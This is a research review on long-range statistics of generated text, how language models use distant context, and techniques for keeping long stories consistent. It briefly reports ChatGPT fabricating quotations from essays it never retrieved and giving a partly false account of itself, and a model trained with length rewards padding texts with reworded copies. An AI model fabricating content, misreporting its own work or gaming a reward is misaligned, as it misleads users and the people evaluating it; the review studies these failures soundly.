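A year later, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, compared million-word texts generated by several kinds of model, including better-trained LSTMs. Only the neural networks showed any long memory, and only "to a limited degree". N-gram models showed none, and neither did a grammar that built a separate tree for each sentence. The grammar's result is consistent with Lin and Tegmark's argument, which depends on a tree that covers the whole text.

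### Literature compared with GPT-2

*Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023) measured autocorrelation with word embeddings. Its human texts were seven long works, including *Don Quixote*, *War and Peace* and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, in up to five languages. For all but one of the texts in the main comparison, a power law fitted the decay of autocorrelation clearly better than an exponential. In the English *Don Quixote*, measured at distances of up to 40,000 words, the power law was off by 20% on average and the exponential by 44% or 66%, depending on the type of embedding.

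They then generated about 10,000 words each with the base version of GPT-2 and with S4, which has a different architecture, at default settings. In the S4 text, the autocorrelation fell exponentially. In the GPT-2 text, it followed a power law at long distances but fell much too slowly. The exponent was 0.027, while English literature averaged about 0.2 and never went below 0.1. Between 10 and 1,000 words, the autocorrelation falls by 60% with an exponent of 0.2, but by only 12% with an exponent of 0.027.

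GPT-2's text differed from literature because its words stayed too similar over long distances, not because it forgot its subject too fast. Repetition could explain this, since a text that keeps returning to the same few words changes little from one page to the next. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov concluded that generating long texts may require models that don't write one token after another. They based this on one sample from each of two small models, at a single setting, which is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

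### Temperature and phase transitions

The choice of setting turned out to matter a great deal. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, a paper they revised in June 2026, varied only the temperature. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small base model, and sampled without a nucleus threshold. They replaced each word with its part of speech, kept the first 1,024 tags of each text, and measured how the positions of proper nouns correlate. The same network produced three different curves:

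| Temperature | Correlation at long distances | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Levels off above zero | Repeats a phrase |
| 1 | Falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2 | Closest to human text |
| 1.6 | Falls clearly faster | Incomprehensible |

Nakaishi and colleagues compare this to a magnet, whose atoms line up when it is cold and point in all directions when it is hot. At the critical temperature in between, correlations follow a power law. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and small models trained on five other languages behaved much the same way. The researchers conclude that natural language itself is "critical", or balanced between repetition and disorder.

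*States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) found a similar sequence in longer texts by two newer small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Both models continued the opening of *Moby-Dick* to 10,000 words (the paper treats tokens as words), with ten texts at each temperature. The texts were periodic below a temperature of about 0.8 and gibberish at very high temperatures. Between 0.7 and 1.0, the autocorrelation followed a power law, but only over distances of up to about 2,000 words. When Mikhaylovskiy included distances of up to 6,000 words, Qwen's texts showed no reliable power law at any temperature.

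The two studies are compatible, because the sequences that Nakaishi and colleagues analysed were too short to show a break at 2,000 words. The break is a real difference from the literary works, where the power law extended over the whole text. But Mikhaylovskiy forced the models to continue to the required length, even if the text was already complete. A 1.5-billion-parameter base model is also a poor guide to what a large model of 2026 would write.

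A power law also doesn't prove that a text comes from a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built an artificial language on a tree like Lin and Tegmark's, with 16 symbols and texts of 1,024 symbols in their main test. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the exact probability of every next symbol without training a model. They sampled texts at different temperatures, and mutual information followed a power law at every one, though at high temperatures as few as three points remained for the fit. Raising the temperature made the decay steeper, with no sudden change.

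Real language is less regular than a fixed tree, so Kühn and Rosenow don't rule out a phase transition in trained models. But their experiment shows that temperature alone can change the curve, even when the predictions are perfect. They note that Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) found that temperature strongly affects long-range correlations in texts generated by LSTMs, and that one temperature matched human writing best.

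### Book-length texts by newer models

In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) studied much longer texts. Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 stories from a prompt that asked for a single story in 20 parts. GPT-5's stories averaged 601,000 characters, about the length of a novel. For each model, Tanaka-Ishii drew 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books.

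Tanaka-Ishii counted repeats as seq-rep-n does, but with letters in place of tokens and for sequences of every length m. She used the counts to estimate S(m), the effective number of different sequences that the text draws on. One of the two formulas she fitted is

log₂ S(m) ∝ m^β

A high β means that the variety grows quickly as the sequences get longer, so the text reuses less of its earlier wording. The table gives the average β for the measure that counts rare sequences most:

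| Model | Average length, characters | β, generated | β, human texts of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo reused more wording than the human writers, and the two GPT-5 models reused less. Tanaka-Ishii thinks human authors build long texts by referring back to earlier passages, and the models do this less. She suggests next-word prediction and limited use of the context as possible causes, but the study didn't test either.

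The result can also be read more favourably, since many readers would want less repeated wording in a novel. GPT-5's average is only about one standard deviation above the human average, so many human books score as high. GPT-5 was also close to the human average on another of the paper's measures, how fast the longest repeated passage grows with the length of the text.

More importantly, β doesn't measure how far apart repeats are. The repeats in Tanaka-Ishii's example novel are at most about 60 characters long, and they count equally whether they are one page or 300 pages apart. Shuffling the chapters would barely change β. The result therefore reflects how much wording a text reuses and can't show whether distant parts are connected.

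*Coherence in natural and artificial texts*, a 2026 conference abstract by Nhek of Italy's National Research Council, reports a more positive result. A "contemporary LLM" wrote long texts by repeatedly continuing its own output, and on several statistical measures these texts came close to human books of similar length. When the sampling was highly random, the measures of scaling stayed within the human range, but the measures of information did not. The abstract doesn't name the model or give the lengths, the number of texts or the temperatures, so it is hard to say how far the result extends. Still, the result suggests that the failures of 2017 and 2023 are not a permanent limit of models that write one token at a time.

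### Statistics and coherence

A text could match the human curve perfectly and still not make sense. If a 100,000-word novel says that Mara has a brother, changing a single word in a later chapter can contradict this. For any distance d, the change affects at most two of the many thousands of word pairs that far apart, so the curve stays practically the same. A power law also appears in Kühn and Rosenow's artificial language, whose 16 symbols mean nothing, and Lin and Tegmark found one in human DNA.

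In Pythia-160M, correlation depended on temperature in nearly the same way after 128 of the model's 143,000 training steps as it did at the end of training. At that early stage, most of its low-temperature texts still repeated a single word or symbol, such as "the the the".

A mismatch between generated and human text is just as hard to interpret. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) points out that well-calibrated token probabilities should in theory reproduce the structure of natural language, but only if the program samples from them unchanged. A low temperature or a nucleus threshold changes the probabilities, so the text may have the wrong statistics even if the model learned the right ones. The result also depends on which human text is used for comparison. By the rare-word measure, the *Wall Street Journal* has a much shorter memory than Shakespeare, probably because a newspaper consists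 of many unrelated articles.

A correlation between words 1,000 positions apart doesn't show that the model used the earlier word when it wrote the later one. A story that begins on a ship may still be at sea ten pages later only because each page continued from the one before. To test whether the distant text had any effect of its own, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the model's predictions change.

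## Do models use distant context, or mostly the words nearby?

Experiments that remove or change distant text test for shallow contextual modelling, the idea that models predict mostly from nearby words and surface patterns. This could mean that a model ignores distant text altogether, or that it uses distant text only as an unordered set of topic words, which would keep a story about boats on topic but not record who locked the shed. It could also mean that the model processes distant text correctly but gives more weight to what is usual.

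Suppose a story establishes on page one that Sally is a man. A model that calls Sally "she" on page 40 may have had page one available but followed the usual pattern, since Sally is a woman in most writing. Nearby sentences can also set up a pattern that leads a model to contradict an earlier fact. If Sally has no arms, but John, Sarah and Billy have each just waved to a passing runner, the most natural next sentence has Sally waving too.

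These possibilities predict different results when someone changes the distant text:

| If the model... | Shuffle the distant words | Replace them with other text on the same topic | Change one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores distant text | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| uses it only for topic words | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| reads it but favours what is usual | Worse predictions | Worse predictions | Predictions change, but too little if the fact is unusual |

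### Is coherence in the eye of the reader?

In a well-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that the coherence of generated text is an illusion. They reason that speakers have intentions, share common ground with their listeners and form a picture of what the listeners think. When people read any text in a language they know, they therefore imagine an author and work out what the author must have meant, even if nobody meant anything by it.

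"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model learns only from the form of language, so its output can't be based on an intention, a model of the world or a model of the reader. It calls such a model a stochastic parrot because the model stitches together sequences of words according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The paper notes that newer models take in much more context than n-gram models, and it doesn't claim that they ignore distant text. It includes an answer by GPT-3 about a Russian mercenary leader that stays on its subject for a whole paragraph. Bender and colleagues call such text "seemingly coherent" because they think the reader supplies the coherence.

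Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it does, because only a speaker's intentions determine which linguistic conventions apply on a given occasion. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) responds to a related argument, that a system trained only on strings of symbols can't produce words that refer to anything. The people who wrote the training data used those strings to talk about real things, and the paper argues that this history is enough to connect a model's words to the same things.

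Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that generated text is coherent, without assuming that chatbots have minds or intentions. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays for a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays it had not retrieved and made up quotations from them. When Guinzburg objected, it explained that one website was more restricted than another, and that it had left out certain details "because I never saw them". Parts of this explanation were also false, but it answered the question, drew a comparison and gave a cause, which are the relations that linguists look for in coherent human text.

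A forum essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates at least seven claims that people make when they call models "stochastic parrots". According to the essay, the claim that models are just tables of transitions between words has been refuted, but the claim that reasoning requires being answerable to other people still stands because better engineering can't disprove it.

Readers supply a lot of coherence, as when they infer that a conference is the reason for a trip to Istanbul. But the same readers find some generated texts coherent and others not, so the texts themselves must differ. Even a generous reader can't reconcile the claim that Mara has a brother with the claim that she never had one. An author's intentions don't guarantee consistency either, because a novelist with a clear purpose can still forget the colour of a character's eyes. Experiments can answer the separate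 question of whether page one affects page 40.

### Changing the distant text

Most of these experiments measure perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the words of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) ∑ log p(xᵢ | context)), summed over the N tokens

A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. If changing part of the context doesn't raise the perplexity, the model was getting little help from that part.

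In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues tested how an LSTM uses context. Removing everything more than about 200 tokens back raised its perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with unrelated text did. Beyond the latest sentence, only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs made much difference. These results are consistent with the LSTM using distant text for topic words.

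The first transformers, the type of network behind today's models, did not always use context from further back. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023), Guan and Huang fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Its predictions stopped improving significantly after about 100 tokens of context. The limit was about 160 tokens for words that had already occurred in the text and about 50 for new words.

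Guan and Huang suspected that models loop because they rely mostly on nearby words. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary articles, on random sentences, and on random sentences chosen so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words. Under greedy decoding, 60% of generated texts looped after training on articles, 96% after training on random sentences, and only 1.7% after training on sentences that shared almost no words with their neighbours. The last result is hard to explain by reliance on nearby words, because those sentences also contained no long-range patterns to learn. It fits better with the evidence that models learn to loop from repetition in their training data.

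In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a network that could read about 8,000 tokens, on 49 old books from Project Gutenberg. Perplexity stopped falling once the network had 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling up to 6,000 earlier tokens, or replacing them with a passage from another book, made almost no difference overall as long as the most recent 2,000 stayed intact.

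Distant text mattered for a few tokens, but this didn't show in the averages. The network was better at predicting a word, such as the name of a character who returns after a long absence, if the word had occurred thousands of tokens earlier. It also learned to count chapters. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the real Chapter V heading, the loss on the correct number rose by more than 10, which means its probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000. Novels benefited more from distant text than magazines or textbooks did.

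Sun and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise how a book continues. Given a passage, the network had to assign a higher probability to the true next 128 tokens than to five other passages from the same book. Giving it more than 2,000 tokens of context didn't improve its performance. The researchers concluded that the network used distant text only superficially, mostly to copy rare words.

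The network's design may explain part of this. In 20 of its 22 layers, each token could attend only to nearby tokens, so only the other two could draw directly on distant text. The result shows that a long context window doesn't guarantee much use of distant text, but it is weak evidence about networks that can attend to the whole text in more of their layers.

### Retraining on damaged text

There is another problem with shuffling the input of a finished model. The model has never seen shuffled text, so it may do worse because the input is strange, even if no useful information is missing. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this by training a new model for each kind of damage. They used the GPT-2 design and Wikipedia articles. The share of useful information that a change removes is

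lost share = (loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) ÷ (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

Suppose the average loss is 3.00 without the distant text, 2.95 with it, and 2.97 when it is shuffled. The distant text lowers the loss by 0.05 and shuffling raises it by 0.02, so shuffling removes 40% of the benefit.

In the main experiments, O'Connor and Andreas damaged a passage of 512 tokens and left the following text intact. The table gives the lost share for the first 256 tokens after the damaged passage and for the next 256, which are further away from it:

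| Change to the earlier passage | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three across the whole passage | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Keep only names, dates and quantities | 39% | 31% |
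| Replace it with earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling all the words in the passage removed 84% of the useful information for the more distant tokens. It would have removed none if the models had used the passage only as a bag of topic words. Replacing the passage with other text from the same article also worked poorly, though that text was usually on the same topic. So the topic-word explanation, which fitted the LSTM of 2018, already failed for a small transformer in 2021.

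Some changes that destroy the meaning remove surprisingly little useful information. Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet for the nearer tokens it removed only 14% of the useful information. Deleting everything except the nouns removed 20%. These models apparently relied much more on which words appeared, and which words were close to them, than on who did what to whom.

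The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. For the more distant tokens, the models predicted slightly better when they had only the content words of the earlier passage. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that deleting the other words reduced overfitting to the training data, since it can't have added information. The percentages are also shares of a small gain, as extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

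### Why average predictions can mislead

A small average gain doesn't prove that a model uses distant text poorly. Most words in a novel depend mainly on the sentence they are in. Suppose only 10 tokens in a passage of 10,000 depend on something in chapter one, such as whether Mara has a brother. A model that forgets chapter one gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.005 when it should give 0.75. The loss on each rises by about 5, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 0.005. Perplexity rises by half a percent, which would be hard to see on a graph even though a reader would notice ten contradictions.

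There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 proof by Sharan and colleagues that when the mutual information between a sequence's past and future is limited, longer contexts improve predictions only marginally on average, even for an ideal predictor.

These experiments also measured how well the models predicted text written by people. O'Connor and Andreas noted that their results don't show how the same changes would affect text the models generate.

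### Long-context tests of newer models

A more direct method is to put a fact in a long text and ask a question that depends on it. *Lost in the Middle* did this by giving models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varying that document's position. The models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes did worse than when it answered from memory with no documents. A model that ignored distant text would not have done well with the answer at the beginning, so distance alone can't explain the result.

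Many tests of this kind are too easy because the question repeats words from the sentence that answers it. A model can then find the answer by matching words, using the same kind of copying that induction heads perform. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues introduced NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes most of the shared words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect the question to Yuki.

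GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Of the 13 models tested, all with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 fell below half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. The models sometimes found and used distant facts, but they became much less reliable when no matching words showed where to look. Writing a novel requires finding such facts all the time. The sentence "Mara grew up as an only child" doesn't contain the word "brother", so nothing in it matches the earlier scene at the lake.

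Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems, tested 18 models later that year, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its report, *Context Rot*, found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on very simple tasks. In one task, the models had to copy a long series of identical words with a single different word somewhere in it, and they placed that word correctly more often when it came near the start. In one of the searches for a hidden fact, the fact's position made no notable difference, so the dip in the middle that earlier models showed doesn't always occur.

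Chroma also found that models located a hidden fact more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent text. If the models had used only isolated words, the order should not have mattered. Perhaps a sentence that doesn't belong stands out less in a logical argument, but Chroma didn't establish the cause.

Newer models can connect passages over much larger distances. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found explicit contradictions that Wan and Chen had planted about 100,000 words apart. A model that ignored distant text could not do this, and neither could one that treated it as a list of topics, because a contradiction usually leaves the topic unchanged. However, the model had instructions to look for contradictions. A model writing chapter 30 has no such instruction and has to recall Mara's brother while writing about something else.

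### What models represent internally

Researchers can also look inside a model for information that doesn't appear in its answers. In 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model had written any of that line, features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside it. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept.)

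A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers changed its activity to see what happened. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model had chosen a possible ending and then written towards it, although it produced one token at a time. This is strong evidence against the idea that each word follows only from the few before it. But the plan covered fewer than a dozen words, and the experiment doesn't show that a model writing a detective story has decided who the murderer is.

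In 2023, Li and colleagues (not the ContraDoc or ConStory-Bench teams) tested whether training on sequences of symbols can produce a model of the world. They trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal state, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to match. An Othello board is much simpler than a novel, but the result contradicts the general claim that a network trained only on form can't represent what the form describes.

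Stories require a similar skill, which researchers call entity tracking. A typical test lists the contents of several boxes, describes a series of moves and asks what is in each box at the end. If Mara's key moves from the first box to the third, a model that only associates "key" with the first box will give the wrong answer. Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that some models failed at this. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the models trained on both text and computer code tracked the contents reliably. Code may help because programs constantly assign values to names and change them, but comparing existing models can't prove that this was the reason.

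### Do models notice incoherence?

De Langis and colleagues compare models' internal responses with their stated answers. They use 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on human readers. Both stories in a pair contain the same key sentence, such as "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries". In one version Mary has never worried about her diet, and in the other she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

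All six models in the study gave the key sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the model's internal state, to tell the two versions apart. They applied it once at the end of the key sentence and once at the end of the story. Finally, they asked the models to rate the coherence of each story from 1 to 7. The table shows how accurately each method separated the two versions, where guessing would give 50%:

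| Model | Probe at the key sentence | Probe at the end of the story | The model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The internal states at the key sentence separated the stories better than the models' ratings did. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings came closest to reflecting the difference, averaging 6.5 for the coherent stories and 4.6 for the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings averaged 6.6 for both. Asking for a true-or-false answer instead of a rating didn't help, and the reasoning models sometimes flagged harmless details. For example, Qwen3-8B described it as odd that a character called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

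The comparison somewhat favours the probe. De Langis and colleagues trained it on labelled stories and directed it to the relevant part of each story, whereas a model had to judge a whole story without knowing which sentence mattered. A rating of 6 out of 7 may also be reasonable for some of these stories, because they don't strictly contradict themselves. In one, a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, but people do break their diets. In another, a family is caught in a rainstorm in the desert, which is unusual but possible.

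To test whether the internal signal reflected surprise more than incoherence, the researchers used a third version of the stories, in which an explanation removes the conflict. In Mary's story, an acquaintance overheard a remark about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed it was about Mary. The cheeseburger is still unexpected after so much talk of health food, but it no longer contradicts anything.

Probes separated this version from the incoherent one with only 41% to 64% accuracy. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models may register an unexpected event without representing the incoherence itself. But if the probes were detecting only surprise, they should have easily separated the explained version from the ordinary coherent one, which contains nothing surprising. Their accuracy on that comparison was only 43% to 54%. There may have been too few stories for the probes to learn either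 distinction.

In another comparison, the models were more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's traits. General knowledge is enough to make desert rain unlikely, but Mary's diet is known only from the story. Human readers spent about the same time on the key sentence in both kinds of story. The models' results fit the idea that general knowledge influences them more than what a particular story has established, though the comparison used only 10 stories of one type and 15 of the other.

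### Stated facts against usual patterns

Judging by the Sally example, models should follow the text when it agrees with ordinary usage and struggle when it doesn't. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) deliberately created conflicts between the text and ordinary usage. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o and several open models, without example sentences. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so correct answers looked very different from the models' training text. Each model produced 50 answers per rule.

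Every rule in the published results was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Copying familiar word sequences could not produce these answers. However, performance varied widely between models, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output. The instructions were short and close to the answer, so the experiment shows that familiar patterns can interfere even when distance is not a factor.

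*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes a middle position that fits these results, in which a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data and the context determines which patterns it uses and how. For instance, after a single example of the made-up idiom "winking at pringles" (meaning "to indulge in frivolity"), models could interpret new sentences that contained it. Context can therefore give words a meaning they have never had before. On this account, when the context is weak or ambiguous, the model falls back on the usual pattern.

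Current models do use distant text. The claim that they use it only for topic words fits the LSTM of 2018 better than any model now in use. It remains plausible that common or nearby patterns sometimes outweigh distant text in determining what a model writes. This is a much weaker criticism than saying that models ignore distant text, because the tendency can shrink as models improve. No experiment has yet measured how often it causes the contradictions in novel-length stories by 2026 models.

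### Failing to store a fact and failing to use it

When a model contradicts chapter one of a story, it may have lost the relevant fact or failed to use it. Suppose chapter one says that Mara has a brother. The model permanently loses that fact if the chapter drops out of the context window, or if a summary that omits the brother replaces the chapter. If the chapter is still in the window, the model can attend to it, so a contradiction must have some other cause.

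Probe accuracy fell between the key sentence and the end of the story, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost the information about the problem or just hadn't copied it forward. A probe at the last token reads only the state at that position. As de Langis and colleagues acknowledge, the information may still have been present at the key sentence, where the model could attend to it.

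A simple way to tell the two failures apart is to stop a model just before it contradicts itself and ask it about the fact. If the model answers that Mara has a brother but the resumed story calls her an only child, it could retrieve the fact but didn't use it. Zhang and colleagues' study of snowballing errors suggests that this happens, since GPT-4 could usually identify its own false claims when shown them separately.

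Losing a fact and failing to use it need different remedies. A larger context window or a better summary can keep a model from losing a fact, but neither will stop it from contradicting a fact that is already in its context, as when it calls Sally "she" despite what page one says.

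## What makes long generated texts more consistent?

Testing which remedies reduce inconsistency can help identify its causes. If a model contradicts chapter one because it has lost track of the facts, a record of those facts should help. If it has the facts but no plan for the story, an outline should help more. If it makes errors that it would detect on rereading, checking and revising the text should remove them. Most published systems combine several remedies, so experiments that remove one component at a time provide better evidence about causes than overall scores do.

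### Training on long outputs

In 2024, models that could read 100,000 tokens rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to the answers models learn from during instruction training. They trained an open model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of the same 180,000 examples, which left out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 words to 2,000 added fewer than 2% of the examples but doubled the limit.

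The researchers then added 6,000 examples, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long, that GPT-4o had written one section at a time. Two small open models trained on this mixture could write more than 10,000 words. The short answers were therefore mostly a result of how the models had been trained, not of an inability to keep track of longer texts.

Long examples alone were not enough, though. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained on 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, many of them web pages, paired with instructions that a model had written to fit them. The resulting model scored zero for length on requests for 4,000 words or more, which means every answer was less than a third as long as requested.

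A model that writes at length may still contradict itself. Bai and colleagues tested whether the long outputs held together by having two other models predict them token by token. Both predicted the later parts better than the earlier ones, which the researchers took as evidence of long-range connections. But repetition also makes a text easier to predict.

Ordinary training scores a text one token at a time, so it doesn't directly reward a well-organised whole. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning, which can reward a finished text. For each request, the base model Qwen2.5-32B wrote a group of answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average:

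Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive Aᵢ makes answers like answer i more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The researchers calculated Aᵢ separately for length, writing quality and format, then averaged the three values. A model trained on human preferences scored writing quality, and the format score included a penalty for repetition.

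A model judged responses to 100 writing requests, and its choices gave each training method an Elo rating, where a higher rating means more wins in direct comparisons. Supervised training that included LongWriter's examples scored 964. Reinforcement learning scored 1,221 when the model planned in writing before answering, and 1,447 when it had also first trained on 30 billion tokens of text, mostly books. With neither the planning nor the extra training, reinforcement learning scored 668, well below supervised training, so rewarding whole texts was not enough by itself.

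The rewards also taught the model to pad some texts to the required length with slightly reworded copies of earlier passages. Penalties on repeated n-grams, like those in unlikelihood training, don't reliably catch such paraphrases. Neither LongWriter nor LongWriter-Zero counted contradictions, so their results show that training can improve length and overall quality, but not that it makes texts more consistent.

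### Writing an outline first

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. The model could process only 1,024 tokens at once, so as a story grew, most of it no longer fit in the model's input. The system first has GPT-3 write a setting, a list of characters and a three-point outline. It then has the model draft the story in short passages. For each passage, it gives the model the outline, relevant character descriptions, a summary of recent events and the end of the story so far.

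Two small classifiers choose among several drafts of each passage, based on how well each draft continues the story and fits the outline. Finally, an editing step keeps a list of each character's attributes and rewrites passages that contradict it.

Readers judged 60.0% of these stories coherent, compared with 45.7% of stories that GPT-3 wrote from the premise and the most recent text. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time and had readers compare each reduced version with the full one:

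| Part removed | Judged coherent without it | Judged coherent with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and summaries | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Choosing among drafts | 42.3% | 56.0% |
| Editing out contradictions | 60.3% | 57.3% |

The first row can't separate the effect of planning from that of memory, because the researchers removed the summaries along with the outline. The editing step, which directly targeted contradictions, made no clear difference. Its detector was weak. Given a contradictory case and a consistent one, it would rate the contradictory one as more suspicious only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

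A more detailed outline made the stories follow the plan more closely. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) expanded the outline to three levels and added a small network that raises the probability of tokens that fit the current point. Readers judged 67.6% of the passages coherent, compared with 45.1% for Re3. Removing the detailed outline lowered coherence by 12 percentage points and removing the network lowered it by 8, but with only 10 stories, these differences could be due to chance. The passages also followed the outline less closely, and that drop was larger and statistically significant.

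The readers compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words, so they couldn't notice contradictions between distant parts of a story. Characters' names and genders still changed in some stories, and mistakes in the outline led to more mistakes in the text. An outline keeps a story to its planned plot, but it leaves out details that don't matter to the plot, such as whether a character has a brother.

The evidence is mixed on whether models benefit from writing their own plans. When Bai and colleagues trained a model to write an outline before the text, its quality score changed little, from 82.3 to 81.8 out of 100. In LongWriter-Zero, planning before writing raised the model's Elo rating by 553 points, but its score on another benchmark rose only from 8.04 to 8.12 out of 10. Bai and colleagues' model learned to imitate plans by GPT-4o, whereas in LongWriter-Zero the rewards for the finished text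 also shaped the planning. This difference might explain the larger gain, but the studies also used different models and tests.

### Keeping track of the story

In LongWriter, GPT-4o planned long texts and then wrote them from the same plan in two ways. In the first, it wrote the sections in order, with everything written so far in its prompt. In the second, it wrote all the sections at the same time, so no section could draw on the others. On requests for 4,000 words or more, the quality score was 87.5 for the first version and 80.9 for the second, and coherence fell most. Since the plan was the same, the difference must come from access to the earlier text. GPT-4o graded its own writing, but it did so for both versions.

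When the whole text doesn't fit in the window, a system has to decide what to keep. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RecurrentGPT*, had ChatGPT update a summary of 10 to 20 sentences after each passage. The system also stored a summary of every earlier passage and used embeddings to look up the relevant ones. Readers compared versions of the system on science fiction stories of about 6,000 words:

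| Comparison | Full system more coherent | Other version more coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the running summary | 65.1% | 31.0% |
| Without the stored summaries | 71.3% | 27.8% |
| With GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT | 28.1% | 64.9% |

Both kinds of memory helped, but so did replacing ChatGPT with a better model, and by a similar margin.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, stored facts in a more structured form. Their system, DOME, turns sentences into entries with a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number, such as "Mara, has, brother, 1". Before writing a passage, it looks up entries about the people and things involved and gives the model the most relevant ones. It also fills in the details of each part of its outline only when it reaches that part, so the plan can adapt to what the model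 has already written.

In 20 stories by an open Qwen model, 0.56% of the entries conflicted with others, compared with 4.52% without DOME's memory. But the version without memory could look back only two rounds of conversation, so it lacked most of the story. The experiment doesn't show how the memory compares with having the whole text available. The measure may also favour DOME, because it counts conflicts between the same kind of entries that the memory stores.

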